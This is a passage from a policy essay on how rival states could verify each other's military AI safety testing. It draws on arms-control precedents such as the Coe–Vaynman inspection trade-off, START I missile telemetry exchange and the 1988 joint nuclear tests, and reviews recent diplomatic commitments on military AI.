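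The testers could replace the opened pictures, but each new version of the dataset would need new hashes before the next trial. They could also open an entire dataset once the Army has stopped using it. A rival would then see how demanding the Army's tests were three years ago, which is some evidence about its habits but not about the drone now at the border.

### A trusted third party

A neutral body could see what neither side will show the other. The Army would give it the model, both sides would give it pictures, and its staff would run the test on a computer with no network connection. They would then report a pass or fail and destroy their copies. The "trusted agent" in the American manual could not fill this role, because the program manager and the military's own testers set it up.

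*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) notes that a third party could in principle reassure one side without exposing the other, but both have to trust it. The side seeking reassurance may fear that the monitor would keep quiet about cheating, and the side being monitored may fear that spies would infiltrate it. The fear of spies has some basis, because the CIA infiltrated inspection teams of the United Nations commission that looked for banned weapons in Iraq after the 1991 war. A third party that holds several countries' military models would be an even more attractive target. It also couldn't tell from the test alone whether the Army had handed over the model it uses.

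### Why inspection can make a deal impossible

Coe and Vaynman argue that states seldom limit their weapons because inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also see enough to help plan an attack. Fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why limits are so rare, since a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in, and both sides would save the cost of an arms race.

In their model, one state could secretly build a weapon and the other watches for it. Leaving out the model's discount on future payoffs, monitoring is good enough to deter cheating when

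(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the value the deal creates, all of which the cheat could lose. G is what the cheat gains from success, and k is the cost of trying. If λ is 20 per cent, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the right side is 7, and monitoring has to detect at least 62.5 per cent of efforts that have not yet succeeded.

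There is also an upper limit on how much the inspected state can safely show. If monitoring that detects more than 50 per cent of attempts would reveal enough military information to make an attack worthwhile for the other side, no level of inspection satisfies both states. Without this limit, the states in the model would always reach a deal, because the inspected state could open up until the other was satisfied.

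Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They did not limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material had fallen. While the United States was trying to overthrow him, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and of the security service that protected him. American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had none. A state that refuses to open its AI test data may likewise have reasons other than hiding a bad result.

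AI looks like a hard case under this theory. A weapon needs more intrusive inspection if it is small, quick to produce, deployable from many sites or similar to civilian products, and a vehicle detector is all of these. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma, in which states want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Test results also put the information that would reassure a rival in the same table as the information that is dangerous to reveal, as with the drone's recall in snow.

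### Replies to the argument

One of the theory's cases shows that the trade-off can change. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators later limited continuous monitoring to one factory on each side. For the Soviet factory, the Americans devised a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987. A pass-or-fail test of a detector works on the same principle, but the sensor measured a physical object, and nobody has an equally dependable way to measure whether a model is safe.

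The Army also has less reason to cheat when sharing safety results than a state that is hiding banned missiles, because neither the Army nor its rival wants the drone to attack a bus by mistake. The Army still has some reason to cheat, because reporting a failed test could delay the drone or embarrass the officials who approved it.

The American think tank NIPP (2026) argues that hostile states will not limit capabilities they consider critical to their goals, and that Washington tends to keep observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, better inspection methods would not produce many treaties. This objection applies less to exchanges of safety evidence, which don't require anyone to give up a weapon.

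Others are more hopeful. An analysis of a broad range of past agreements in War on the Rocks, a security-policy publication, concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, though it too stresses the balance between transparency and secrecy. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreements possible, including some with intensive verification between states. These accounts are compatible with the original theory. A new leader can decide that inspections are less dangerous than the generals claimed, as Soviet leaders did before the 1987 treaty.

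Coe and Vaynman chose their three historical settings for variety, not at random, so the cases show that the trade-off has blocked important deals but not how often. Earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home can block a treaty only because no acceptable inspection would satisfy them. This explanation is plausible but hard to separate from ordinary political opposition.

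### Missile telemetry under START I

Rival states have exchanged weapons test data before. START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear missiles, covered telemetry, the measurements a missile broadcasts during a flight test. With a few exceptions, each side had to broadcast its telemetry without encrypting or jamming it, so that the other side could record it.

The two countries also exchanged tapes of the recordings, normally within 50 days of the flight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Telemetric Information*. The tapes came with a description of how the missile encoded its data and a profile of its acceleration. The receiving side could ask to acquire playback equipment, and had 45 days to complain if a tape was incomplete. The tester then had 30 days to explain or send a new copy. The countries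 later allowed 65 days for the data needed to interpret the tapes, as an amended text from the Federation of American Scientists shows.

From this information, experts could estimate how much weight a missile could carry and how many times it manoeuvred to release a warhead. These figures helped determine how many warheads counted against the treaty's limits. To protect some secrets, each side could encrypt part of the data on up to two flights a year of one existing type of missile, but it could never encrypt data about how the rocket stages worked.

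Russia resisted exchanging telemetry from missile tests when it negotiated the New START treaty with the United States, which took effect in 2011. Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was only occasionally testing old ones, so it thought it would reveal more than it learned. They compromised by agreeing to exchange data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. The treaty's protocol excluded telemetry from the reentry vehicles that carry the warheads. The American defence secretary said the United States didn't need the data to check compliance. The two sides shared it to understand each other's forces better, and a drone owner would have a similar aim. The arrangement depended on political relations, and Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process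 in 2023, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

Two armies could copy the idea of sharing an equal, small number of tests, but AI tests lack much of what made missile telemetry useful. A missile launch is hard to hide, while an army can test a detector in a locked room. Each side could also record the broadcast from the other's missile and compare it with the tape it was given. A rival given a log file from the Army's computer would have no recording of its own to check it against.

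Experts could also learn a lot about a missile from one flight, because acceleration depends on thrust and weight, whereas one run of a detector on a desert road reveals little about how it will do in snow. Missile engineers could tell the other side how to convert each number on a tape into a speed or a time, but nobody can do this for the millions of numbers inside a vision model. And a missile type stays in service for years, while the contractor may retrain the detector before the 50 days are up.

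### The 1988 joint nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited the explosive power, or yield, of underground nuclear tests. A dispute over how to measure yields delayed its ratification for years. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two countries settled the dispute with an experiment planned by specialists from their weapons laboratories. Each country would set off one nuclear explosion while scientists from both measured the yield on site.

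The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), it was meant to make it easier to agree on verification measures for the 1974 treaty. The second followed at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on 14 September. In another statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said the two explosions had shown that its preferred method, CORRTEX, was effective and non-intrusive. CORRTEX uses a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and scientists calculate the yield from how fast the cable shortens. The White House was not a neutral judge of its own method, but both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

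The two countries tried out their measuring methods before they had to rely on them for a treaty, and that part of the approach suits AI. Two armies could build a simple vehicle detector with no secrets in it, let one side hide a fault, and see whether the other side's inspectors find it. They would learn which inspection methods work without exposing a real weapon. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet delegation in Nevada, thought the personal contact between the scientists was the main result, and engineers who test detectors together might gain as much from it.

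The comparison fails when a rival tries to apply what it has learned. The 1988 teams had to agree on one number, the yield, and both understood the physics that produced it. No single number measures a drone's safety, because the same drone may be very safe in an empty valley and dangerous near a town. A method that finds a planted fault in a simple detector may also miss a natural one in a much larger model. An explosion is over once scientists have measured it, but a drone's safety depends on what it does after the test, with software that may have changed and against an enemy who was not there.

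### What states have promised

The broadest promise on testing is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US State Department launched in 2023. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The endorsing states agreed that military AI should undergo appropriate and rigorous testing within its well-defined uses and throughout its life, and that they should make sure critical safety features have not degraded in systems that keep learning. The declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections. Each state decides what testing is appropriate and how much to publish about it, so a rival can confirm that a government made the promise and sometimes that it has written rules, but little more.

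The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose expert group adopted a report on 4 September 2026 covering its work since 2024, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, 2026). Nearly 130 countries had agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, a step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (AFP, in Geo News, 2026).

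The convention's 128 member states met in Geneva in November but could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a majority had earlier backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that the United States and Russia weakened the text over several days. Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and "elaborate" replaced it on the last morning. A reference to prohibitions and restrictions was also removed.

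The states eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but did not settle its content or whether it would be binding. Løvold, who favours a treaty, may describe the bargaining differently from other participants, but Ziegler also calls the outcome a minimal consensus. Until the states agree on its content, the instrument cannot oblige any of them to test a weapon or let others check the results. Because the convention works by consensus, a single state could also block any inspection rules that others proposed later.

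After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America.

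None of these public accounts mentions a commitment to test military AI or to let the other side check. Human involvement is also hard to confirm from outside. A rival that sees a missile hit a truck cannot tell whether a soldier studied the target, pressed a button without looking or was absent.

The incident channel could be more useful. After a mistaken attack on a bus, the Army could send the drone's test records through it to support its claim that the attack was an accident. The rival would have good reason to suspect that someone had written the records after the attack. If the Army had published a hash of the records a year earlier, the rival could at least check that they were older than the attack.
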